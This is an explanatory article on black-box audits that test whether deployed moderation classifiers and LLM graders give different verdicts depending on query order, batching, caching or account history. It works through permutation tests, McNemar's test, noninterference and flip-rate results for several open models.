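# Black-box audits for whether deployed AI classifiers depend on query order or batching

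## What does it mean for a verdict to depend on order or batching?

A content classifier is a program that sorts items, such as comments, images or messages to a chatbot, into those a platform allows and those it blocks. Large platforms rely heavily on them. Roblox (2025), an online games platform, reported an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, and its filter for personal information alone handles 370,000 requests a second at peak.

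A deployed classifier can give different answers to the same comment, although operators and users mostly treat it as a mathematical function that always gives the same one. A language model that judges 25 comments together has the other 24 in its input when it judges each one. The hardware may process one user's request together with a stranger's, and the system may return an answer stored an hour ago instead of computing a new one.

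An outsider can check whether any of this changes the answer with a black-box audit, which uses only the inputs an auditor can send and the outputs the service returns. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) worked out the logic of such tests for websites that collect data on their visitors. Their analyst has no access to the program, little control over its inputs and a limited view of its behaviour. An auditor of a moderation service has somewhat more control, since she can choose what to send.

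### From score to verdict

In the simplest case, the model computes a score for the item, and the software compares that score with a threshold to decide whether to flag the item or pass it. OpenAI's moderation endpoint (an address to which other programs send requests) returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm and a yes-or-no field named "flagged". A forum can act on that field or set its own threshold on the scores. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so policies built on the scores may need recalibration. A verdict can therefore change from one month to the next even if other queries have no effect on it.

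Suppose the threshold is 0.50. A comment that scores 0.49 in one setting passes, but the same comment is flagged if it scores 0.51 in another. If the same 0.02 shift took the comment from 0.10 to 0.12, it would pass both times and nobody outside would notice the change. Small shifts in score therefore change the verdict only for items already close to the threshold.

OpenAI's endpoint is a dedicated classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train such a model on thousands of examples that people have labeled safe or unsafe, and that the model is not given the written policy and has to infer it from the examples. Other services use a general language model and put the rules in the prompt. Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, includes a sample prompt with one message and a list of unsafe categories, and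 the model is told to return a "violation" field set to true or false. In another version, the model is told to return a risk level from 0 to 3, and the developer decides at which level to block.

A language model's verdict is the answer it writes, but that answer still depends on underlying scores, the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next word. If "true" and "false" are almost equally probable, a very small change can determine which one it writes.

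Some services combine small, fast classifiers with slower reasoning models. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs the classifiers first and sends the content they flag to a reasoning model. A comment that scores just below the classifier's threshold never gets the second review, so a tiny shift in that score can determine whether that review happens.

### One comment's path through a service

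Suppose a user posts "Go back to whatever hole you crawled out of" on a forum. The post usually passes through a layer of serving software before it gets a verdict. *Clipper* (Crankshaw, Wang and colleagues, 2016) described a general-purpose layer that sat between applications and models and used caching, batching and other techniques to answer faster. The path below is a composite, and a given service may skip some of the steps.

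The forum's software first builds a request. It can send the comment alone, or it can put the comment in one prompt with others and have a language model give a verdict on each. This is the first point where other comments can affect the verdict, and the most direct, because a shared prompt makes them part of the model's input.

The server may then check a cache. *Triton Response Cache*, from an older edition of NVIDIA's documentation for its Triton serving software, describes how the server reduces the model's name, its version and the input to a short number called a hash. If the cache already holds a result for that hash, the server returns it. Otherwise the model runs and the server stores the result. NVIDIA also describes a version that keeps the results outside the server, in a Redis database. With either version, a user may receive a verdict computed for someone else's earlier query.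 That query may even have contained a different text, since two inputs can produce the same hash, though NVIDIA considers this unlikely.

In *How We Scaled Bert To Serve 1+ Billion Daily Requests on CPUs*, an engineering post from Roblox, machynist and kippinitreal (2020) reported that a cache of one million entries answered 40% of requests to a production text classifier. They justified the cache by saying that "the model response for the same text input is always the same", which is the assumption an audit would test. The assumption was reasonable for their system because they ran the classifier on ordinary processors (CPUs), one text at a time. They also noted that graphics processors (GPUs) work best when inputs come in batches. By 2025 Roblox had moved its personal-information filter to GPUs, but Roblox does not say in its account whether the new system batches requests.

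If the cache has no answer, the request joins a queue. According to NVIDIA's *Batchers*, Triton can combine waiting requests into a batch in the order they arrived, and an operator can let it delay a request briefly (100 microseconds in the example) so that others can join. Higher-priority requests may go first. Language models write their answers piece by piece, and a server can form a new batch at every step, so the requests processed alongside the comment may change while the model is still writing the verdict. The user can't see any of this batching, which depends on other people's traffic.

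When the model runs, the way the server has grouped requests into batches can affect how the hardware rounds numbers. The last digits of a request's score may therefore change, even though requests in the same batch are independent in theory. A change this small can move a score from 0.4999 to 0.5001, which flips the verdict if the threshold is 0.5, but it can't move a score from 0.10 to 0.90.

After the model scores a comment, the software applies the threshold and decides what to do, and this decision can depend on the user's history. Anthropic suggests that a developer might block high-risk queries automatically and flag users with many medium-risk queries for human review. The same comment could then have different consequences for two people, even if it gets the same score. An auditor may see only the action against the account, so it helps to distinguish that action from the verdict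 on the comment.

Last, the service stores a record. It may cache the verdict, to be reused for the next identical comment, and add it to the account's history. At Roblox, the consequences for a user who keeps breaking the rules increase from a brief warning to the loss of voice chat. One doubtful verdict can therefore affect later ones.

### Four meanings of "batching" and "order"

People use these two words for at least four arrangements, and a test of one of them reveals little about the others.

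| Arrangement | What happens to the comment | Who arranges it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-prompt batch | It stands in one prompt with other items, and a language model writes a verdict for each | Whoever writes the prompt, often the forum |
| Slot | It comes first, twelfth or last in the list inside that prompt | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Server batch | The hardware computes its request together with separate requests | The serving software, from whatever is waiting |
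| Earlier queries | It meets a cache or an account history that previous queries have filled | Past traffic, including the user's own |

Membership, meaning which other items share the batch, can be varied separately from slot, an item's position in the batch. An auditor can shuffle the same 25 comments to change their slots but not the membership, or keep one comment in twelfth place and replace the other 24. A shuffle also changes the order of a comment's neighbours, which may have its own effect.

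It is often unclear from the interface which arrangement applies. According to OpenAI's reference page, the moderation endpoint accepts either one string or an array of strings and returns a list of results. Accepting and returning lists does not mean that the model processed the items together. For instance, *OpenAI Moderation*, a documentation page from the software company Mozilla.ai, describes a wrapper around the same classifier that takes a list but screens the strings one at a time.

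"Batch" can also mean just a list of jobs. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests in one submission at half the usual price, and lists content moderation among its uses. Anthropic states that it handles each request independently and does not guarantee the order of the results. The text of one request therefore does not enter another, but this does not settle which requests the hardware computes together. Anthropic's moderation guide uses a similar name for a different method. To cut costs when speed does not matter, it recommends putting several messages in one prompt, numbering them by position and asking which to moderate. A developer could combine the two methods by submitting thousands of requests with 25 comments in each.

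### Separability, flip rate and repeat noise

Let *d*ᵢ(*c*) be the verdict on item *i* in context *c*, with 1 for flag and 0 for pass. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) call a grader's decisions separable if *d*ᵢ(*c*) = *d*ᵢ(*c*′) for every item *i* and all its contexts *c* and *c*′. In their study, the context consists of the item's slot, its neighbours and their order. The definition also works if the context includes the server batch and earlier queries. A classifier that is separable in this wider sense gives an item the same verdict whatever its batch, slot or history. Its scores may still vary, as long as none of them crosses the threshold.

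The flip rate between two conditions is the share of items whose verdict differs between them. If an auditor sends 1,000 comments, each in its own prompt, and then sends them again in shared prompts, and 30 verdicts change, the flip rate is 3%. Changes in both directions count. If 15 of those 30 comments were newly flagged and 15 newly passed, the total number of flags would stay the same, and an operator who tracked only totals would miss all 30 changes.

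Accuracy hides flips in much the same way. Xie and Alanwar show that the flip rate equals *e*_A + *e*_B − 2*e*_AB, where *e*_A and *e*_B are the shares of wrong verdicts in the two conditions and *e*_AB is the share of items with wrong verdicts in both. If accuracy is 80% in both conditions, the flip rate is 0% when the errors fall on the same items and 40% when they fall on entirely different ones. In tests of five small open models, new random batches of 25 changed 11–22% of decisions on harmful comments and short student answers, while a standard measure of ranking quality hardly changed.

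Some verdicts change even when the request is identical, because the model may pick its words partly at random or the server may batch the request differently the second time. Repeat noise is the flip rate when an auditor resends the same request without deliberately changing anything, and it is the baseline for judging any other flip rate. Tschantz and colleagues describe how Guha and co-workers made this kind of comparison in a study of Google's advertisements. Guha's team visited twice with one user profile and once with another, and attributed a difference to the profile only if it exceeded the difference between the two identical visits.

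Xie and Alanwar measured a related baseline by generating the same prompts one at a time instead of in server batches, and 0.5–2.1% of decisions changed. They could vary this on purpose because they controlled the server. An outsider usually cannot, so she can't distinguish the influence of other people's requests from the ordinary variation between repeated queries, even though that influence is, strictly speaking, a breach of separability.

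For a classifier with no noise, one changed verdict is enough to refute separability. In Xie and Alanwar's formula, two independent contexts disagree about item *i* with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the item gets a flag in a random context. The factor of 2 is there because either context may be the one that flags. The contexts disagree half the time for an item with *p*ᵢ = 0.5, and about 2% of the time for one with *p*ᵢ = 0.99. The average disagreement over all items is zero only if every *p*ᵢ is 0 or 1, which means the decisions are separable. A finite test without flips suggests only that flips are rare in the contexts it tried, so it is weaker evidence for separability than a flip is against it.

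A noisy classifier needs a statistical comparison. With repeat noise of 1%, about 10 verdicts in 1,000 will change when the same queries are simply resent. Thirteen changes after swapping neighbouring queries would therefore be little evidence of dependence, whereas 110 would be hard to attribute to chance. The definition should also require only that the probability of a flag, rather than each verdict, stays the same in every context. Tschantz and colleagues similarly adapt noninterference, an older notion from computer security under which one user's inputs do not affect the outputs another user sees. They use a probabilistic version for systems that behave partly at random.

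### Why it matters

Some dependence on other queries is intended. A platform can justify treating a user's tenth insult more severely than the first, but it could not justify removing a post because of which other users' posts were in the same prompt.

Xie and Alanwar give an example from the grading of school answers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, marked a correct answer "correct" with a probability of 0.97 when it graded the answer alone. In two random batches of 25 it marked the same answer "partial", once with a probability of 1.00, and in a third batch "correct" again. Relabeling the items or rewording the instruction made no difference. So when items share a prompt, a verdict can change even if the model is nearly certain both times, not only when the probabilities are close, such as 0.49 against 0.51. If this happens to a forum post, a reviewer who later looks at it on its own will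 not find the cause.

The other reason is that a developer who checks a classifier one item at a time and then runs it in batches has not tested the arrangement the public encounters. Anthropic tells developers that larger shared prompts might slightly lower quality and that finding the best size may take some experimentation, but average quality can hold steady while individual verdicts change. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) makes a similar argument about server batches, based on a study of whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Kadadekar found that genuine changes were rare, at roughly 0.16% after a manual check. He recommends running the safety test at the batch setting the service actually uses, and does not advise against batching. Even rare changes can affect many messages when volume is high. At 6.1 billion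 messages a day, an effect on one verdict in a million (an illustration, not an estimate for Roblox) would reach about 6,000 messages daily.

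## How does a permutation test detect the dependence?

When some verdicts differ between two runs, an auditor can use a permutation test to judge whether the order or grouping of the queries changed them, or whether repeat noise would have changed as many anyway. The test needs no model of the classifier. She randomizes the order or grouping and records the verdicts. Then she calculates how often chance alone would produce an association between the verdicts and the order or grouping at least as strong as the one she observed.

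The classic example is a tea-tasting experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests and randomization tests* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) revisits it. Fisher wanted to know whether a lady could taste if the tea or the milk had been poured first. He mixed eight cups, four each way, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a lady who couldn't taste the difference would have a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right four.

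### The steps

In an audit, the classifier takes the lady's place and the queries take the place of the cups.

1. The auditor states a null hypothesis, the claim she will try to reject. Here it is that every verdict would have been the same under any other order or grouping she might have drawn.
2. She draws the order or grouping at random. The result is called the assignment.
3. She sends the queries and records the verdicts.
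4. She computes a statistic, a single number chosen in advance that should be large if the dependence exists. An example is the number of posts that get a flag only when they follow a violating post.
5. She draws a new assignment by the same random procedure, pretends that it was the one she used, and recomputes the statistic from the verdicts she already has. She repeats this *B* times.
6. She computes the p-value:

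*p* = (1 + number of shuffled statistics at least as large as the observed one) / (*B* + 1)

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as hers if the null hypothesis is true. If she draws 999 shuffles and 14 of them equal or exceed the observed statistic, *p* is (14 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.015. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when *p* is below 0.05 or 0.01.

The last two steps need no further queries, so extra shuffles take only computing time. If there are few possible assignments, as with the tea, she can list them all instead of sampling. The p-value is then the share of assignments whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one.

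### Why the p-value is valid

A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any threshold α with probability at most α. With a valid p-value, an auditor who rejects at 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when order makes no difference. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), a textbook on statistical guarantees for predictions, proves that permutation tests in general give valid p-values.

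The auditor drew the assignment she used, *a*₀, and the later ones, *a*₁ to *a*_B, by the same random procedure. Under the null hypothesis, she would have got the same verdicts with any of them, so the statistic for *a*₀ is as likely as any other to hold any given rank. *p* is at most *k*/(*B* + 1) only if at most *k* of the *B* + 1 statistics, counting her own, are at least as large as hers. In any list of numbers, at most *k* entries can meet this condition. The probability that hers is one of them is therefore at most *k*/(*B* + 1), as validity requires. Ties only make *p* larger. The verdicts may be noisy, as long as the noise does not depend on the assignment.

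The 1 in the formula counts the assignment the auditor actually used. Without it, *p* could be zero, which looks like certainty. With 19 shuffles, this could happen by chance in one audit in 20 even if order made no difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that statisticians often left the 1 out until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 that this can produce far more false alarms than the threshold allows.

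Because of the added 1, *p* can't fall below 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles and 0.001 for 999. The number of possible assignments also limits how small *p* can get, however many shuffles are run. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Guha's comparison of three browser visits couldn't give a p-value below 1/3!, about 0.17, however different the advertisements were.

The proof relies on exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. They need not be independent. Suppose a separable classifier flags 30 of 100 posts and the auditor sends the posts in random order. If the first 30 verdicts are all flags, the other 70 must be passes, so the verdicts depend on one another. They are still exchangeable, because the random order made every arrangement of the 30 flags equally likely.

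An analyst can assume that the data she has found are exchangeable, or she can make data exchangeable by randomising. Hemerik and Goeman distinguish these two cases and put Fisher's experiment in the second, because its logic depends only on the random serving order. An audit also falls in the second case, so the shuffles in step 5 must come from the same procedure as the original draw.

Shuffles from some other set can give a false result even when each looks harmless. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give an example with four exchangeable numbers and the sum of the first two as the statistic. The analyst compares the original order with just two others, which both swap the first pair with the last pair and so have the same sum. The p-value is therefore 1/3 whenever the first pair has the larger sum, which happens half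 the time. A valid p-value would be that low at most a third of the time. They fix the test by choosing one of the three rearrangements at random, undoing it on the data, and applying all three to the result to get the orders for comparison. The p-value then equals 1/3 with probability 1/6.

### Forty posts, each sent twice

Suppose an auditor suspects carry-over, an effect of an earlier query on a later verdict. She picks 40 borderline posts and sends each one twice, once directly after a post that clearly violates the rules and once after a harmless one. For each borderline post, she tosses a coin to decide which of these two submissions comes first. Thirty posts get the same verdict both times. The other ten get different verdicts, and nine of them are flagged only after the violating post.

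If the preceding post makes no difference, each borderline post would have received the same two verdicts in the same order whichever way its coin fell. The coin would have determined only which verdict was labeled "after a violating post". Swapping the labels changes nothing for the 30 posts whose two verdicts match. For each of the other ten, the flag would have been equally likely to get either label.

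Ten coins can fall in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. One of these puts all ten flags under "after a violating post", and ten put exactly nine there. The one-sided p-value is therefore (1 + 10)/1,024, or about 0.011. If the auditor had also been testing for an effect in the opposite direction, she would double it to about 0.021.

This calculation is McNemar's exact test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes. The method starts from a table of the pairs:

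| | Flag after harmless post | Pass after harmless post |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag after violating post** | *a* | *b* = 9 |
| **Pass after violating post** | *c* = 1 | *d* |

Here *a* + *d* = 30. McNemar's test ignores these 30 pairs and computes the probability that at least *b* of *b* + *c* fair coins show heads:

*p* = Σ C(*b* + *c*, *k*) / 2^(*b*+*c*), summed from *k* = *b* to *b* + *c*

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With *b* = 9 and *c* = 1, the sum is again 11/1,024. A permutation test over all 2⁴⁰ sequences of the original coins gives the same answer, because each pattern of the ten coins that matter occurs in exactly 2³⁰ sequences.

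The evidence for carry-over is that nine of the ten flips went in the same direction. The 25% flip rate doesn't show carry-over by itself, because a very noisy classifier could flip just as often without it. That classifier's flips would tend to go both ways, and a five-to-five split gives a p-value of about 0.62.

The coin flip also matters because, if the auditor had always sent the violating post first, a service that grew more lenient during the audit could have produced the same nine and one. A cache that returned the first verdict when the borderline post was sent again could hide a real effect, but it couldn't create a false one. The design is also less able to detect effects that last for many queries. When the violating post comes first, it is still in the account's history when the borderline post is sent again after the harmless one, so a lasting effect raises the flag rate in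 both conditions and shrinks the difference between them.

### One comment in eight batches

The same reasoning works for grouping. An auditor puts one borderline comment in eight shared-prompt batches and randomly chooses four to have hostile neighbours and four to have friendly ones. The classifier flags the comment in exactly the four hostile batches. She could have chosen the hostile batches in 70 ways, and only one matches the flags perfectly, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

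In an experiment this small, even one exception greatly weakens the evidence. If the comment also gets a flag in one friendly batch, five of the 70 choices, including the real one, fit equally well, and *p* rises to 5/70, about 0.07. With flags in three hostile batches and one friendly one, *p* is 17/70, about 0.24.

The unit to shuffle is the batch, even when the auditor follows several comments in each one. Suppose she puts five borderline comments in each of the eight batches, and the classifier flags all five in every hostile batch and none in the friendly ones. She has 40 verdicts, but she still made only one choice among 70, so *p* is still 1/70. If she shuffled the 40 verdicts individually, she would be comparing her result with about 138 billion ways to label 20 of them "hostile", and *p* would be about seven in a trillion. Almost none of those labelings could have occurred, because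 the five comments in a batch always share the same hostile or friendly surroundings. Anything peculiar to that batch's prompt can also shift all five verdicts together.

Tschantz and colleagues measured how much this kind of error can matter. They ran ten automated browsers at once, randomly labeled five as the experimental group, and treated all ten alike, so there was no real difference to find. Each browser collected up to 50 advertisements. They repeated this for 20 runs and applied a chi-squared test, a standard test for counts that assumes independent observations, to the individual advertisements. The test showed a significant difference in 12 runs, although a valid test at the 5% level should do so in about one. Permutation tests that shuffled whole browsers gave one false alarm in 20 runs with each of three statistics. All three false alarms came from the same run, in which the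 browsers had collected unusually few advertisements.

The valid tests detected real effects almost as often as the chi-squared test. When the experimental browsers first visited websites about cars, the two best permutation tests detected the difference in 18 of 20 runs, and the chi-squared test detected it in all 20.

Treating items as separate may cause less error when the batches are prompts. Xie and Alanwar computed the uncertainty of their flip rates by resampling whole batches. For one other quantity, the part of the batch effect due to membership, they also compared standard deviations calculated with and without allowing for shared prompts, and these differed only by a factor of 0.90 to 1.19. An auditor can't know this factor in advance for somebody else's classifier, so shuffling by batch is safer.

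The auditor should shuffle whatever she originally assigned at random, which is not always the batch. If she deals 200 comments at random into eight batches, she should shuffle the individual comments among the batches.

### Noninterference and cause

Both examples test a form of noninterference, a security property that Goguen and Meseguer introduced for systems with several users and that Tschantz and colleagues adapted for outside audits. The definition divides a system's inputs and outputs into H (high), which traditionally holds sensitive information, and L (low), which an untrusted user can send and see. In a classifier audit, L can be the test items and their verdicts, and H can be the queries around them.

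Write *L*(*x*) for what remains of a sequence *x* after everything in H has been deleted, and *q*(*x*) for the outputs the system produces from the inputs *x*. The system has noninterference if, for all input sequences *x* and *y*,

*L*(*x*) = *L*(*y*) implies *L*(*q*(*x*)) = *L*(*q*(*y*)).

If two runs differ only in the surrounding queries, the verdicts on the test items must be the same or, in the probabilistic version, have the same distribution.

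Tschantz and colleagues connect this definition to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation. In that account, *X* has an effect on *Y* if setting *X* to different values, with certain other inputs fixed, changes the probability distribution of *Y*. They prove that a system has interference exactly when, for some fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs have an effect on the low outputs. An auditor can therefore treat a question about information flow as a question about cause and effect, and use the methods that scientists use for drug trials. The answer is statistical, since Tschantz and colleagues also prove that no black-box analysis can settle the question with certainty.

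The theorem requires the low inputs to stay fixed, but an outsider can't fix all the inputs to a live service. In the study of Google's advertisements, for example, advertisers kept changing their instructions to Google. Tschantz and colleagues therefore treated Google and its advertisers together as the system under test. For a moderation service, the equivalent is the whole service, including its caches, its servers and other users' traffic. A small p-value shows that the auditor's order or grouping affected verdicts somewhere in that system, but not necessarily through the model.

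### When the test units affect one another

Many statistical methods assume that the treatment given to one unit does not affect another. This is implausible for queries that all go to the same service. Tschantz and colleagues tested the assumption for browsers. In each round of their experiment, a fresh browser visited car websites and then collected up to 50 text advertisements from the *Times of India* site. In a randomly chosen half of ten rounds, seven more browsers collected advertisements from the same page at the same time. They ran the experiment four times, twice with ten rounds and twice with 20.

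| Rounds | Different advertisements, browser alone | Different advertisements, browsers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 25 |
| 10 | 46 | 33 |
| 20 | 58 | 47 |
| 20 | 57 | 52 |

In all four comparisons, the browser received a wider range of advertisements when it ran alone, although the last gap was small. If chance alone decided the direction, all four would come out this way one time in 16. Tschantz and colleagues reported no significance test for these counts. They argued that researchers must justify assuming that units do not affect one another, and that their results made this assumption doubtful.

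A permutation test does not need this assumption. Under the null hypothesis, the auditor's random draw affects no verdict, either on the item it was meant for or on any other. The full list of verdicts would therefore have been the same under every assignment, and the proof of validity uses only this fact. The verdicts can depend on each other in any way, such as through a shared server or an account history, without producing extra false alarms.

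This protection applies only to testing whether an effect exists, and the size of the effect is harder to estimate. If a violating post raises the flag rate for the next ten queries, it will also raise the rate for some borderline posts that immediately follow harmless ones, so the difference between the two groups will understate the effect.

### Choosing a statistic

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the p-value is valid for any statistic the analyst fixes before she sees the data. The choice determines which kinds of dependence the test can find. Three simple statistics suit different suspicions:

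| Statistic | How to compute it | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict against position | Difference between the average position of flagged and passed items | A steady rise or fall in flags along the sequence or prompt | A change confined to the middle |
| Verdict against preceding verdict | Number of flags that come directly after a flag | Runs of flags | An effect that skips a query, or one that depends on the earlier text but not on its verdict |
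| Between-batch variance | Variance of the flag rate across batches | Some batches being stricter than others | Batches that add as many flags as they remove |

Suppose an auditor sends ten posts in random order and the classifier flags the fourth through eighth. Five flags can fall among ten positions in 252 ways. The average position is 6 for flagged posts and 5 for passed ones, and 174 of the 252 arrangements give a difference of at least 1, so the first statistic gives *p* = 0.69. But the flags form one unbroken run, which happens in only six arrangements, so the second statistic gives *p* = 6/252, or about 0.024. To also detect the opposite pattern, in which a flag makes the next one less likely, the auditor has to count unusually low values of the second statistic as extreme too.

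For the third statistic, suppose the auditor randomly splits 20 comments into two batches of ten, and the classifier flags eight in one batch and two in the other. If the other comments in a batch don't affect whether a comment is flagged, a random split would divide the ten flagged comments at least this unevenly about 2.3% of the time. A change between the two prompts, such as in the state of the server, could also cause the gap, so a small p-value does not by itself show that the other comments in the batch were responsible.

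All of these can fail when the context raises some verdicts and lowers others. The auditor can still detect this by repeating each condition. Suppose she sends every post four times and randomly chooses two of the four sendings to follow a violating post. Ten posts get two flags and two passes. For eight of these ten, both flags fall in one condition and both passes in the other, though which condition gets the flags varies from post to post. If the condition has no effect, each of the ten posts has a 1/3 chance of such a split, because two of the six ways to choose two sendings out of four produce one. The probability of eight or more such splits among the ten posts is then 201/59,049, or about 0.003.

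A permutation test can miss a real dependence if its statistic is poorly chosen. In the runs where the browsers had visited car websites, Tschantz and colleagues also tried a statistic that recorded only whether a browser saw any advertisement with a car-related keyword. It detected the difference in none of the 20 runs, while counting those advertisements detected it in 18, because the yes-or-no statistic discarded most of the information. For the same reason, if a service returns scores as well as verdicts, an auditor should normally use both.

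Tschantz and colleagues suggest using a pilot study to choose the statistic, and warn against running several tests and reporting only the lowest p-value. An auditor who wants to use several statistics can combine them into one number, for example by putting them on a common scale and taking the largest, and recompute that number for each shuffle.

### The bias in "flag rate after a flag"

One natural statistic for carry-over is the share of flags among the verdicts that come directly after a flag. In short sequences this share is lower than most people expect, even if every verdict is an independent toss of a fair coin. With F for flag and P for pass, three tosses can fall in eight ways:

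| Sequence | Verdicts after a flag | Share of flags among them |
|---|---|---|
| FFF | F, F | 1 |
| FFP | F, P | 1/2 |
| FPF | P | 0 |
| FPP | P | 0 |
| PFF | F | 1 |
| PFP | P | 0 |
| PPF | none | – |
| PPP | none | – |

The six shares sum to 2½, so their average is 5/12, or about 42%. Yet four of the eight verdicts that follow a flag in the table are flags. The average falls below half because it gives each sequence the same weight. FFF contributes two flags after a flag but counts no more than FPP, which contributes a single pass.

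An auditor who tested many accounts with three queries each and averaged the accounts' shares could conclude that a flag makes the next flag less likely, even when there is no carry-over. The bias could also cancel out a real tendency for flags to follow flags, and the auditor would miss it.

She can avoid this by comparing the observed share with its values in shuffled sequences instead of with the overall flag rate. In a sequence with two flags and one pass, the overall flag rate is 2/3, but the shares for the three possible orders are 1/2, 0 and 1, which average 1/2. For a sequence of 20 verdicts with ten flags, the average share over all orders is 9/19, or about 47%, where she might have expected 50%. The shuffled values have the same bias as the observed one, so the bias doesn't affect the comparison. She has to shuffle within each account's sequence and set a rule in advance for sequences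 in which nothing follows a flag. If she counts pairs of consecutive flags instead, she doesn't need that rule, because the count always exists.

### Why logged traffic will not do

Shuffling the verdicts in a log of ordinary traffic cannot replace the experiment. It would take less work and still produce a p-value, but that p-value would not measure dependence on order, because nobody drew the original order at random.

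Suppose a log contains ten posts. The first five are insults from a quarrel between two users, and the other five come from a polite exchange about gardening. A perfectly separable classifier flags the five insults and passes the rest. Only six of the 252 possible arrangements keep the flags together, so shuffling gives a p-value of about 0.024, the same as for the ten posts that the auditor sent in random order. In that earlier test, the unbroken run of flags was evidence that order mattered, because the posts had been randomly ordered. In the log, the small p-value correctly shows that the verdicts are not exchangeable, but this is because the quarrel put the insults next to each other before the classifier saw them.

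A service can also produce runs of similar outputs on its own. Tschantz and colleagues loaded a *Chicago Tribune* page 200 times in each of two browsers, at one-minute intervals, and plotted the advertisements. Each browser seemed to get certain kinds of advertisements for a while and then switch to others, though it did the same thing every minute. A researcher who changed her own behaviour halfway through could easily have mistaken such a switch for a response to that change. For this reason, Tschantz and colleagues raised a concern about a study by Latanya Sweeney, who had searched Google for characteristically black and white first names over a month and found more advertisements with the word "arrest" for the black names. Sweeney did not describe how she allocated the names to her searches. Tschantz and colleagues had no particular reason to doubt her result, but they had to assume proper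 randomisation to analyse it.

Passive monitoring is like an observational study, from which researchers can infer causes only with further assumptions. For example, an analyst who shuffles only posts from the same conversation must assume that their original order was as good as random, which is false when some of them reply to an earlier insult. If she can query the classifier, it is simpler to resend the logged posts in an order she has randomized herself.

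## How much do verdicts change when many items are judged in one prompt?

Operators put many items in one prompt mainly to save money. A provider charges for every token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt, and a moderation prompt contains the rules as well as the post. In its moderation guide, Anthropic estimates that a billion posts of 100 characters each come to 28.6 billion tokens, or about 29 per post. If the rules take another 5,000 tokens, a forum that sends every post alone pays for 5,029 input tokens per post, nearly all of them for the same rules. If it puts 25 posts in each prompt, it sends the rules once for every 25 posts, and the figure drops to 5,000/25 + 29 = 229 tokens per post.

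Researchers who label text also have a financial incentive to batch. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculated that coding 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 calls if each call codes one text on one variable, but only 4,000 if each prompt holds 25 texts and asks about all four variables. Batching this way cuts token costs by more than 80%. They tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets that experts had already coded, with up to 1,000 tweets in a prompt. Six of the eight stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy in batches of up to 100. This is good evidence that batching can preserve average accuracy, but it doesn't show that individual labels stay the same.

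The sample prompts in Anthropic's guide show that batching can also change the question. The model must write true or false for a single message, but when given several, it lists only those that violate the rules. Any message it leaves out passes, even if the model overlooked it in a long list.

### Two routes from neighbour to verdict

A language model writes its answer from left to right, and each new piece depends on everything before it. Let *x* be the texts of all the items in the prompt and *y*ₜ the verdict on the item in slot *t*, counting from zero. The probability of a full set of verdicts is then

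P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₀ | *x*) × P(*y*₁ | *x*, *y*₀) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₀, *y*₁) × …

Every factor contains *x*, so the text of any item can affect the verdict on any other. The last comment can affect the verdict on the first, because the model has the whole list before it starts to answer. Xie and Alanwar call this the text channel. The later factors also contain the earlier verdicts, which form the verdict channel. If the model has just written "harmful" six times in a row, those six verdicts are part of its input when it judges the seventh comment.

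Under this formula, a model could in principle learn to ignore the neighbours, so auditors have to measure how much they affect its verdicts.

### Flip rates in nine models

Xie and Alanwar used three tasks with 2,000 items each. In the harm task, the models rated social-media comments on a five-level scale, and a comment counted as flagged at level 2 or above. Level 2 covers insults and harassment aimed at a person. In the grading task, the models marked short answers to science questions as incorrect, partial or correct, and the decision was whether the answer was correct. In the stars task, they guessed the customer's star rating from the text of a Yelp review, and the decision was whether the rating was at least four.

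Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged each of the 2,000 items alone and in three random partitions, each of which split the items into 80 prompts of 25. The models always chose the most probable next token instead of sampling at random. For grading and stars, the prompt also included a statement that each item is judged on its own.

Almost any change to a prompt alters some verdicts, so Xie and Alanwar added two baselines to their run without server batches, which measures numerical noise. One renamed the items' labels from "c0" to "m0" and so on, and the other reworded the instruction. These edits changed more decisions than the noise did, up to 8.4% on harm and grading.

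The table gives the flip rate between two random partitions. The number in brackets is that rate minus the largest of the three baselines, in percentage points.

| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (+8.7) | 12.9% (+8.2) | 3.9% (+1.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+7.1) | 3.6% (+2.0) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (+8.6) | 10.7% (+6.5) | 2.9% (+1.6) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (+9.8) | 21.7% (+13.3) | 3.5% (+1.4) |
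| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (+9.7) | 15.6% (+7.6) | 2.9% (+1.6) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (+7.3) | 9.1% (+6.3) | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (+9.1) | 10.3% (+5.7) | not run |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (+5.8) | 5.9% (+4.2) | not run |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (+7.9) | 10.6% (+6.3) | not run |

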